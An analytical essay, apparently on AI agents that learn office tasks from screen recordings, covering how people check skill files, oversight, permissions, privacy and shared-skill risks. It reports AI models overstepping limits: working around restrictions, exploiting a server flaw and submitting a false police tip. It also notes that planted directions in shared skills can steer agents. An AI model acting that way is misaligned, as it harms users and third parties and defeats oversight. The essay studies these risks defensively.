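She has one big advantage over these participants, since she has filed dozens of expense claims and they had probably never compared two statistical models. But the holidays suggest that knowing the subject isn't always enough. Participants often discussed the method in general terms instead of going through its steps.

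*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested a closer equivalent of a skill file, a list of steps for an agent to follow in an everyday task. The 248 participants were ordinary crowdworkers. Three of the study's six plans were flawed. For example, one combined two actions in one step, and the agent then skipped a transaction.

About half the participants could edit the plans before the agent followed them, and their edits lowered average quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Editing clearly improved only the plan with the combined step, from 2.0 to about 2.3. The three good plans, which started at 5.0, fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. People also mostly trusted whatever plan they got, even if it was flawed. The study's measure of well-placed trust, which runs from 0 to 1, was never higher than 0.27 in any group on the three flawed plans and never below 0.75 on the good ones.

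These people were editing plans for tasks the researchers had given them, whereas the employee would be editing a plan for her own task. No study has yet tested how well non-programmers find errors in skill files made from their own recordings, which is the case that matters most here.

### Is it easier to check a procedure than to write one?

Defenders of the access claim can reply that recognising an error takes less ability than writing a procedure. Most people can spot a wrong turn in directions to their own home, even if they would give poor ones themselves.

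Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*. They translated faulty AI-written programs into structured English and asked two experienced programmers whether each fault was visible in the translation. The fault was visible in 156 of 191 cases for one model and 169 of 203 for another. In 86% to 91% of those cases, a reader needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it to see it.

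But those figures measure what a reader *could* notice, and they come from experts who had the test results and error messages in front of them. Almost half of the visible faults, the largest group, arose because the original request left something open and the model made a plausible choice. A reader can recognise such a choice as wrong only if she knows what she wanted.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a system that highlights the lines that seem least consistent with the request and prompts the user with a specific question about each. Across the models and test sets, this raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. A language model stood in for the user in these tests, but a smaller study with real users also had good results. A recorder could similarly prompt the employee with "You changed the approver from your line manager to Maria Lind. Should I always do that?"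 The employee would probably find that more useful than a request to approve the whole page.

Skill files often give readers little to check against. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) scanned 878 cybersecurity skills for four things that help people understand what a skill will do.

| What the file tells the reader | Share of skills |
|---|---|
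| What inputs, tools or evidence it relies on | 92.1% |
| What kind of result to expect | 63.0% |
| Where it does and doesn't apply | 51.4% |
| An example task, sample or expected outcome | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

The percentages are approximate because the scan looked for words and headings such as "Sample Output", and Wen didn't compare its results with a person's reading of the files. They also don't measure how well anyone understood the files.

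An example would help a reader check the expense skill's work: "For a $52.00 ticket bought on 11 November, the form should show 11 November, $52.00, cost centre 4120 and my project lead." The reader can compare those four entries with the screen. However, agents sometimes reuse old values from their instructions, so it would be safer to keep the example in a separate file that the agent doesn't open when it files a claim.

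### Would a diagram help?

Participants in the ALLOY study liked its workflow diagrams and rated how understandable they were at 6.5 out of 7. One person found breaking a task into boxes "much easier than writing a bunch of prompt all at once", and another wanted the AI to supply a rough workflow to adjust. These comments describe how easy the diagrams felt to use. The study didn't plant errors in the diagrams to test whether people would find them.

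The results for diagrams were less encouraging in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which did measure error-finding. Twelve employees of a large technology firm reviewed the finished work of a computer-use agent that had answered questions by searching the web. They used one of three summaries to decide whether each answer was correct.

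| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different questions, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' explanations support the same conclusion. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a process look orderly even when the process contains the wrong price.

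The list of assumptions works differently because it shows users things they never specified. For the expense claim, it might include "I assumed that this trip was not a client visit." The employee could easily forget to check that condition, but she would know at once whether the assumption was right.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around this idea and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the agent's original display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the original display.

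Clearly separating the steps of a written account may provide some of the benefit of a diagram. Virk and Liu repeated their study with 18 new participants and clearly marked steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing task in this form noticed that the model had tried only one price, compared with five of ten before. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Adding two alternatives to every step removed the gain on this task, and only four of nine people noticed the problem. The alternatives were often technical, and participants had trouble judging them. Skill files usually number their steps, so the employee would already have this help.

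### Can test runs replace reading?

The employee who can't judge a page of directions may be able to judge a completed form. People tend to work this way. ALLOY's users often changed a workflow's structure before running it, but they found mistakes in behaviour by looking at the results. One user saw that the agent had extracted the wrong departure information and corrected the directions for that step.

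Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026), in *ValiAssist*, built a tool that combines demonstrations, rules and trials. Instructors who teach programming use it to check AI-written feedback before students see it:

1. The instructor corrects one piece of feedback, for example by removing a hint that gives away the answer.
2. The tool infers a rule from the correction, with a condition ("when") and an action ("then").
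3. The instructor checks the rule and adjusts it if necessary.
4. The tool applies the rule to other students' work, and the instructor sees where it does and doesn't fit.

Sixteen instructors tried both ValiAssist and a version based on natural language. Their corrections to faulty rules were right 77% of the time with ValiAssist and 32% with the other version. The resulting feedback met 91% of their own criteria with ValiAssist, compared with 57%. They also repeatedly revisited their rules after seeing them applied to new cases.

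All of these participants could program, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trials from the effect of the "when" and "then" format. The 32% is worrying for skill files, which are also written in natural language. But the experiment shows that people can turn a correction into a general rule fairly well if the software helps them see where the rule applies.

ValiAssist has a supply of test cases because a class hands in many programs, and the employee has one in last year's claims. She could give her agent the old receipts, have it fill in the forms without submitting them, and compare the results with what she filed. This would expose errors on cases she had forgotten, without her having to think of them herself, but it would miss any rule that had changed since.

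Checking results can also be unreliable. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used an agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten got a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price because it couldn't find one, and only three of those participants noticed. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, letting people step in while the agent worked helped most when the plan was good but the agent tended to pick the wrong travel itinerary. In that case, correct outcomes rose from 3–6% to about 22%, so most people still ended up with the wrong trip.

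Test runs are probably the best of these three replies, particularly when they use old claims whose right answers are on file. They reduce how much the employee must read, but she still has to know what a correct claim looks like. Demonstration therefore makes automation available to the many people who know their work well but write about it badly, though it does much less for people who don't know the work.

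### How people question AI's work

The largest recent measurement of how people specify and check AI work is Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). It uses a framework of 24 behaviours meant to represent safe and effective collaboration with AI, 11 of which are visible in a conversation. Anthropic used Claude models to check for these 11 in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026.

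Users refined their work over several exchanges in 85.7% of the conversations, but the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so a high figure is unsurprising. Conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as the others to include a question about Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to include a remark about missing context.

About one conversation in eight produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these, users gave more direction and did less visible checking.

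| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

A drafted skill also looks finished, so the same pattern may well apply to it. But these conversations took place before the desktop recorders existed, and Anthropic points out that users may have tested an artifact elsewhere, unobserved. The differences are also correlations, so they may arise because people question Claude less when they ask for a web page than when they ask for legal analysis.

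Getting good work out of an AI and noticing its bad work may be separate abilities. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, however, people who rated themselves more expert with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging when to trust the agent's results (correlation −0.195).

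Software could also make people stop and think, but it isn't clear how. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to imagine a key step changing, some did both and some did neither. In the raw results, the group that identified assumptions was the most accurate, but not significantly better than the group that did neither. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, it was the least accurate, at 33% compared with 52%. The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but this result is a poor basis for designing a recorder because it reversed after adjustment.

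### What happens to the person's own competence

Once the skill works, the employee stops filing claims by hand. Most measurements of the effects of this sort of delegation come from other kinds of work. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared people programming with and without a language model. Writing code by hand made up 99.3% of the activity in the implementation stage without a model and 48.2% with one. Eight participants sketched the structure of a program and let the model fill in most of the code. One described "a pressure to just give up and ask for an answer".

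This shows that people practised less, but finding out whether they became worse programmers would require testing them later without help. Some also used the time to plan, and those who distrusted the model's code described examining it more deeply. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that people with more confidence in AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves kept scrutinising its work. This is also a correlation, so it can't show whether using AI reduced anyone's ability.

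The rest is conjecture. An employee who forgot how to operate an expense portal could relearn it in an afternoon. Forgetting what a correct claim looks like would matter more, because she needs that knowledge to judge the skill file. She acquired it by filing claims, and after two years of glancing at completed forms she might have less of it just when the finance department changes its rules.

Someone who inherits a skill file may never have learned how the underlying task works. Anthropic describes a marketing employee whose skill prepares a weekly report. He adds each week's corrections to the file, and because it is plain text, anyone on his team can run the same review. But a colleague could run it for a year without learning where the numbers come from. Similarly, if an employee inherits an expense skill with the instruction "Open last month's claim first", she can't tell whether it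 prevents duplicate claims or is only a habit. She will probably leave it in and pass it on to the next person.

Leaving procedures unwritten isn't necessarily better. Most of the office workers whom CoScripter's designers interviewed had learned procedures by trial and error, and that knowledge could be lost when they left the company. A successor may learn more from a file than from a hurried handover if the file gives the reason for a choice, as in "My project lead approves these because her budget pays for them", but she will learn very little from a file that contains only "Choose Maria Lind".

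Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply by giving one group of new employees a working skill file and having another group file three claims by hand before receiving the same file. Six months later, they could change a rule in the portal and see which group noticed that the skill was wrong. Until somebody does this, filing an occasional claim by hand seems a sensible precaution. It takes six minutes, and the employee may find a wrong step in the file.

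## Oversight of an agent taught by demonstration

An employee who still files a claim by hand now and then will probably recognise a wrong one, but she has to see it in time to do something about it. Oversight is a person's ability to know what an agent will do, is doing or has done, and to stop or correct it, so she can check the agent's work before, during or after filing.

| Moment | What she can look at | What a demonstration adds | What it can take away |
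|---|---|---|---|
| Before a run | The skill file | A real case to check each line against | A statement of goals and limits, unless she adds one |
| During a run | Requests for approval and the agent's steps | The screen to expect after each step | Her suspicion of a wrong step that looks like October's |
| After a run | The log and the submitted claim | A finished example for comparison | A standard of correctness that doesn't depend on October |

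### Before a run

With a recorded skill, the employee can check the file against what she did. Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots from each recording, which she can open from the task that produced the skill. If the draft names cost centre 4120, she can confirm it by looking at October's form. A skill written by hand has no screenshots for a reader to check it against.

Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio of a demonstration. If a user explains aloud why she changed an approver, her reason is kept only if Claude writes it into the skill file. The screenshots stay with the task, so a colleague who receives a copy of the skill may get the directions without the evidence behind them.

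A recording shows what the user did, but she may never have stated what the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI's list of what a draft contains doesn't include limits on the agent's authority. The user can add these limits when she reviews the draft, but only if she thinks of them.

Her employer has a cruder control. In companies that manage Codex centrally, a single setting turns off both computer use and the recorder, which prevents employees from recording good skills as well as bad ones like her expense skill.

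### Is a demonstrated act a permission?

In October the employee pressed "Submit" while the software was recording. Did she thereby permit the agent to press it in November?

There is a decent case that the user authorised the agent to submit the claim. She recorded the task so that an agent could repeat it, and a claim is worthless unless someone submits it. If you show a new assistant how to send out the invoices and then leave him to it, you have authorised him to send them. Recording the task would also be pointless if she had to authorise every click.

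A human assistant knows roughly where his authority ends and can ask if he isn't sure. The employee pressed the button after deciding that one particular claim was right. Her click is evidence that she was willing to submit that claim herself, but it is weaker evidence that she would let an agent judge the next one. She may not even be allowed to delegate that decision, since a company can trust someone to approve payments without letting her hand the job to someone else.

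A sensible default would be for the agent to treat the demonstration as permission for steps that are easy to undo and need no judgement, such as opening the portal and filling in boxes. The agent should need a written instruction before it spends money, sends something to another person, overrides a safeguard or uses special access rights.

**She dismisses a warning.** Suppose the portal warns her that she has already claimed $86.40 this month. She made the same trip twice, so she clicks "Continue". A model could easily turn this into "If a warning appears, click Continue", and the agent would then ignore the one check that catches real duplicates. Comparing screens with the demonstration, as OmegaUse-SOP does, might make this worse, because the expected next screen no longer shows the warning.

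Suppose she also maintains the portal's list of cost centres and files her own claim from the administrator account. The recording contains no refusals, because that account had permission for everything she did. If 4120 later disappears from the list, an agent working in her session could put it back, although the finance department had closed it on purpose. A line in the skill file forbidding this would help, but a separate account without administrator rights would help more, because the portal would then enforce the limit however the model interpreted the file.

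A project lead who wants an agent's help with approving claims records herself approving one. She looks in her paper diary, confirms that the employee travelled on 14 October, and clicks "Approve". The diary is off screen, so the recording includes only the click. An agent that copied it would approve every claim, and the portal would list each approval under her name. If a shared calendar held the same information, the skill file could direct the agent to check there. Otherwise, the agent should prepare the claims and leave the decision to her. The company may in any case require a human approver, and her recording cannot waive that requirement.

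Suppose a user records herself filling in a monthly claim but stops before pressing "Submit". She may want to submit every claim herself, or she may have stopped because it was a practice claim or because the recorder reached its time limit. A model might add "Submit the claim" as the last step because forms usually end that way. It is safer to assume that the agent has no permission to submit. If that assumption is wrong, she only has to make one extra click a month.

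These lines would settle the four cases:

| What happened in the recording | What the skill file should state |
|---|---|
| She dismissed a duplicate warning | "If the portal warns of a duplicate, compare the travel dates on the two receipts. Continue only if they differ. If they match, or if any other warning appears, stop and show me." |
| She used an administrator account | "Use my ordinary account. Never change the portal's lists or settings. If the portal refuses access, stop and tell me. Don't look for another way in." |
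| The project lead approved a payment after looking in her diary | "I approve a claim only after confirming that the trip took place. List the waiting claims with their dates and amounts. Never press Approve." |
| She stopped before submitting | "Save the completed form as a draft and show it to me. I submit it myself." |

People are most likely to forget to say what the agent should do when the condition isn't met. "Continue only if the dates differ" doesn't tell the agent what to do with the unfinished claim if the dates match, so it may improvise.

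A recorder could prompt the user about these moments, since a click on "Approve" or on a warning's close button is easy to find in an action log. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's mentions such a prompt.

### During a run

While the agent works, the employee can approve or refuse its actions, watch its steps, or stop it. A demonstration means she can be called on less often. The system Xiao and colleagues built can limit a person's involvement to screens that differ from the demonstrated ones. This uses her attention efficiently as long as the screens from her October demonstration are also right for November, which they won't be if her project lead is on leave.

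The expected screens also stop being useful if the agent does the task another way. If Codex filed the claim through a plugin or a short program, there might be no intermediate screens to compare, and one approval could cover everything from opening the form to submitting it. The approval request might even be written in code. Whichever tool Codex uses, a short list of the values about to go to the finance department would help her more.

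The number of approval requests also matters. Suppose each of her 12 claims a year takes 15 actions and the agent requests approval for every action. She would answer 180 requests a year, only 12 of them about submitting a claim. By spring she would probably be clicking "Allow" without reading. With one request per claim, just before submission, she could focus on the step where a mistake becomes hard to undo. That request would not catch harm done earlier in the run, so the agent's account should have very limited permissions before that point.

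### How people approve and interrupt

The best figures on how people supervise agents are about programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically.

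| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions or more) |
| Rate of interrupting the agent | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Both figures rise with experience, according to the notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* attributes this to a change of method, in which people stop checking every action and step in when something seems unusual. This explanation is plausible, and the new method may be a good way to supervise. Some of the rise in interruptions could also occur because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one when asked, while a user who has switched off the requests has to interrupt.

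The study, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never wanted. People who found the agent unreliable may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. The figures therefore can't show that any one person becomes more trusting with practice, or that her trust is well placed.

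Users who do get requests approve 93% of them, a figure discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. This rate doesn't show whether users read the requests, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the agent's actions were fine. Suppose 2 of 100 requests are harmful and a user refuses 7. She may have caught both harmful ones, but if she chose the 7 at random, there is an 86% chance that she approved both (93/100 × 92/99). The approval rate is 93% either way, so judging her oversight would require knowing which requests she refused.

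Agents also stop by themselves. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code pauses for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses are useful, but their frequency doesn't show that they come in the right places. Agents seldom ask about a prohibition they haven't been told of, so the employee shouldn't count on the agent to ask about the old portal.

Most of these runs are short enough to watch. The median turn in Claude Code, meaning a stretch of work between the user's messages, lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An expense claim should take a short turn, but someone who runs a recorded skill on 60 claims in a row has to supervise a long run of steps that all look alike.

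Some companies now have software review the agent's actions first. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, allows many commands by rule or confines them to a sealed-off environment, and has a classifier review the rest. The classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, which often lets the agent find a narrower or safer way to proceed. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user even once. People may read requests properly when there are fewer of them. But Cursor's figures don't show how many harmful actions the classifier lets through, and no classifier could detect from the screen that the project lead had looked in her diary.

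These figures don't measure how well people catch mistakes. The user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and in *Plan-Then-Execute* did, and people often missed them. Unlike those participants, the employee has October's claim to compare with, which could make her quicker to spot a change or quicker to accept anything familiar.

### Why a readable skill guarantees little

The agent may still do something the employee doesn't expect, even if nobody has tampered with the file, she has read it, and every line is right.

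One reason is that the model has to interpret the lines. "Compare the travel dates on the two receipts" becomes ambiguous if one receipt is for a return ticket with two dates. The portal can also change. If the finance department replaces the "Save" and "Submit" buttons with one labelled "Save and send", an instruction to save a draft no longer matches any button on the screen. An agent that understood why she wanted a draft would stop there, but another might press the button because it does save the form. And if the agent files the claim through a program, "show it to me" refers to a form that may never appear on her screen.

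Real examples of agents overstepping appeared on 9 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company had found Claude models taking actions on real websites that nobody had intended, some of them on sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
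- submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have done so
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

In most of the cases, the model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

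Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. It claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

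According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's written instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A person would see that a false murder tip is destructive. The model either didn't recognize this or didn't act on it. Whoever wrote the list had thought about what an agent might do on an unknown website and still missed this, so an employee with ten minutes to review a draft will miss things too. That is a reason to list the few consequential acts the agent may perform and have it stop before any other consequential act, instead of listing everything it may not do.

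The report is limited as evidence about recorded skills. It describes selected cases and does not give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The models were working in tests and on Anthropic's internal tasks without a demonstration, which might have kept them closer to the intended path. But a clean recording shows a task in which nothing blocked the user, so it does not show the agent what to do when something does. If a colleague without administrator rights runs the employee's skill and the portal refuses a step, the agent has a goal, a list of steps and an obstacle, much like the models in the report.

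### Stopping as an acceptable result

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

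Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, calls the company's draft code of conduct a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the 37-page draft in training and intended it to guide development from 2027. The code sets out what Microsoft wants, and there are no results yet to show whether training on it works.

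The rule seems right for the expense claim. If the portal blocks a step, the employee finds an unfinished claim and a note explaining why, which does her little harm. An agent that got around the block could do her much more harm, and she might not find out.

The objection is that an agent that stops too often is useless. Its user will loosen the limits or approve everything to end the interruptions, and she may end up with less control than before. Part of the answer is to make each stop quick to deal with. She can understand "I could not choose cost centre 4120 because it is no longer in the list" in a few seconds, but if the message is only "The task failed", she has to read the whole log.

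Stopping isn't always safe, either. If the agent withdraws a faulty claim to correct it, then stops at an unfamiliar warning, the user has no claim in the system and the deadline may pass. A person doing the task would know which half-finished states are harmless, but an uninterrupted recording doesn't show the task left half-finished. The skill file should therefore name a safe place to stop, such as "If you can't finish, leave the claim as a draft, and tell me if you have withdrawn anything."

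### After a run

The agent's log and the submitted claim give the employee a last chance to find a mistake. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the notification email for the police tip went to spam, and Anthropic did not find the tip in its own test logs until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

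The log already contained the evidence, but a log is useful for oversight only if somebody reads it, or software picks out the entries worth reading, before the damage becomes permanent. If the finance department pays claims every Friday, the employee should check hers by Thursday. She should check the claim in the portal as well as the agent's summary, because agents sometimes report success after saving a wrong value.

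A demonstration makes an agent's log easier to read. A user who demonstrated a claim in October can put those steps beside the agent's log for November and look only at the differences, such as a new date, a new amount or an extra click on "Continue". She has to decide whether each difference is right, and also whether anything that stayed the same should have changed. Missing changes are harder to spot because they don't show up as differences. If a cost centre closed in November and the agent still used it, the entry will look normal because it matches October's.

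Recorded skills also tend to repeat their mistakes, which makes those mistakes easier to find. Suppose a department files 200 claims a month with a shared skill, and somebody checks 20 of them at random. If the skill mishandles all 40 claims for client visits, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one. If the agent instead makes unrelated slips in four claims, such as mistyping an amount, the chance is only 35%. A small monthly sample is therefore likely to reveal a faulty line in a skill file, but it can easily miss occasional errors in following the file. A program that compares every claim's amount with its receipt would be better for those.

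The employee files only one claim a month, so she can check them all. If she finds that the agent has ignored an important line that was already right, rewriting it is unlikely to help. The limit should be enforced through the account's permissions or a required approval.

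## Privacy of recordings and safety of shared skills

The employee's recording of her claim may contain other people's messages and names, and if she shares her skill file, other people's agents will follow it.

### What else ends up in a recording

During the six minutes the employee spent on her October claim, she searched her email for the receipt, so the recording shows the subject lines of a dozen other messages. The list of approvers shows her colleagues' names. A chat message popped up, and the recorder captured its text before she closed it. If she logged in to the portal after pressing "Start recording", the software may also have her password, because the recorder logs typing even though the screen shows only dots.

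Anthropic warns users that its recorder captures everything on the screen and anything they say. It tells them not to type passwords and to close files, apps and conversations they don't want to include. OpenAI advises users to choose realistic inputs but avoid secrets and sensitive data. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* recommends recording a sample expense with no account numbers.

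This advice can conflict with the purpose of the recording. If the employee opens the receipt beforehand to keep her inbox off the screen, the recording won't show how to find the receipt. A made-up claim may not need the unusual approver, so the recording might not show that approval. She can avoid most of these problems by logging in first, silencing notifications, recording a real claim and adding the step for finding the receipt to the draft afterwards.

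The person who sent the chat message had no say in this and probably won't find out. The same is true of a colleague at the next desk whose voice the microphone picks up.

Private details can also pass from the recording into the skill file, which is the part people are most likely to share. A draft might include Maria Lind's name, a client's name or the address of an internal site. Software can automatically remove details with a recognisable format, such as card numbers, but it can't reliably detect that a client's name is confidential. When users share a snapshot of a Codex chat, for example, Codex removes secrets that match known patterns, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a list of release notes, still advises users to check for sensitive images and other content.

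### What the companies keep

The chat message could survive in one of the screenshots that Anthropic keeps after discarding the video and audio. Deleting the task removes the screenshots, but then the employee can't use them to check the skill, so it would be sensible to check the skill first.

OpenAI's guide to its recorder doesn't state whether the company keeps recordings, where and for how long it stores them, or whether it trains models on them. The company's general policy on training, including the opt-out for individual users, presumably covers recordings, but the guide doesn't confirm this.

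OpenAI has published more about a related feature called Computer History, which it launched in August 2026. It runs in the background and builds a memory of what someone does on a Mac that ChatGPT can refer to later. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* reports that the feature stores its memory files on the user's computer as unencrypted plain text. Another program with access to those files could read them.

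| | Anthropic's Record a skill | OpenAI's Record & Replay | OpenAI's Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Screen, clicks, typing and speech | Actions and window content | Clicks, typing and app switches, but no screenshots or sound |
| When it runs | For about 10 minutes at most | Until the user stops it | Continuously, unless paused |
| What remains | Screenshots | The guide doesn't specify | Memory files on the Mac |
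| How to delete it | Delete the task | The guide doesn't specify | Delete items from a timeline |
| On company accounts | Team plans, but not Enterprise | Available if computer use is on | Off until an administrator allows it and the user opts in |

### Availability in Europe

At launch, OpenAI did not offer Record & Replay in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK or Switzerland. Its Business release notes up to 20 August and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) from 21 September to 30 October announce no change. The exclusion therefore probably still held at the end of October, although OpenAI could have lifted it without listing the change in the notes. According to Anthropic's guide, its recorder is available only on certain plans and operating systems, but the guide mentions no limit by region.

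OpenAI gives no reason for the exclusion. Privacy law is a likely guess, but the company's other launches don't clearly support any one explanation. The Decoder noted that computer use, which also works by looking at the screen, reached the EU on 16 June, two days before the recorder came out. Computer History was missing from the same regions at launch, but Notebookcheck reports that it arrived there on 20 August, switched off by default. The recorder's delay therefore isn't due to a general bar on software that logs what Europeans type.

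The restriction applies to recording, but a finished skill is only text. Someone in Chicago could therefore record a task and send the skill file to a colleague in Oslo, whose agent could presumably follow it.

### Employers that record their staff

The employee decides when to start her recorder, whereas Meta made that decision for its staff when it collected training data from them. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, citing Reuters, describes software on US employees' computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screen snapshots. When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop, according to a Verge report quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026).

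More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme, and one called it "very dystopian", according to Quartz (2026), citing the BBC. In early June, Meta told staff in a memo that they could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reports that the exemptions were open to some staff and that Meta was strengthening its privacy protections.

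A pause button helps only if you know that something private is about to appear on your screen, so it won't help when a message from your doctor arrives while you are editing a spreadsheet.

Later that month Meta paused the whole programme because recorded data had become visible to other employees. University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "no indication at this time" of improper access. By then nearly 2,000 workers reportedly opposed the programme, according to Turner's *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access*.

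Meta had told staff that it would not use the data for any other purpose. That promise covered Meta's intended use of the recordings, but it did not protect against a mistake in who could open them. Token Runner also found contradictory accounts of whether the recordings ever trained a model, so employees may have been put at risk by recordings that were never used for training.

A recording made to teach an agent can also be used to monitor the person who made it, because it shows how long she takes over each step, how often she makes mistakes and what she does between steps. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes how employers already use technology to track their workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications. It would be tempting for them to add recorded tasks to that data.

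In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Meta used several internal AI systems to help choose whom to include in a layoff of about 8,000 people. One of them was Metamate, which the law firm Carlton Fields describes as an "employee-trained" agent. A judge refused to halt the layoffs, but the court has not decided the merits. Nothing so far shows that recordings from the tracking programme played any part in the selection.

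An employer that wants recorded skills could avoid much of this by letting staff choose which tasks to record and letting them review or discard a recording before anyone else can access it. It is hard to refuse a manager who asks for a recording, so this still isn't full consent. But these controls would have kept most of the private material out of Meta's collection.

### Who owns a demonstrated procedure?

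Suppose the employee has worked out, over several years, how to get travel expenses paid in three days instead of three weeks. She records her method, and the company gives the skill to everyone. Does she have any claim to the skill?

An employee probably has little claim to a skill file under US copyright law. Copyright protects the wording of a document but not the procedure it describes, and an employer usually owns the rights to what an employee writes as part of her job. In this case a model wrote most of the words, and the US Copyright Office doesn't consider text protected if a person contributed too little to it. Other countries' rules differ, and an employment contract may settle the matter.

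In practice, the software's settings may matter more than the law. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* distinguishes sharing a skill from publishing it. If the employee shares her skill with particular colleagues, they can use it but not edit it, and she can withdraw it at any time. If she publishes it, the organisation manages the published copy, though she can keep working on her own. Until she does either, administrators can see the skill's name but can't open its files.

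A company has a fair claim to own a skill that an employee records, since it paid for the hours in which she learned the task, and her colleagues would otherwise lose the method when she left. The claim is weaker for what she brought from an earlier job or taught herself at home. The recording doesn't separate the two, so an employee who cares about the difference has to raise it before she starts recording.

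### Why a shared skill can do harm

A shared skill can cause trouble even if everyone means well. If a colleague in another department uses the employee's expense skill, his train tickets go to cost centre 4120 and his claims go to Maria Lind, which is correct for her but not for him. Because shared skills are view-only, he can't fix this in the skill himself. He has to ask the employee to change it, which would break it for her, or override it with his own instruction.

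A skill from a stranger may also be designed to do harm. Any programs it contains can do the same damage as other programs from an unknown source. Its plain-English directions matter just as much because an agent acts on them. A malicious direction can lead the agent to open files or send messages using the access its user has given it, without any person having to believe the text first.

Anthropic names two main risks. One is prompt injection, in which text manipulates the model into doing something its user didn't intend. The other is data exfiltration, which means sending private information out of the organisation.

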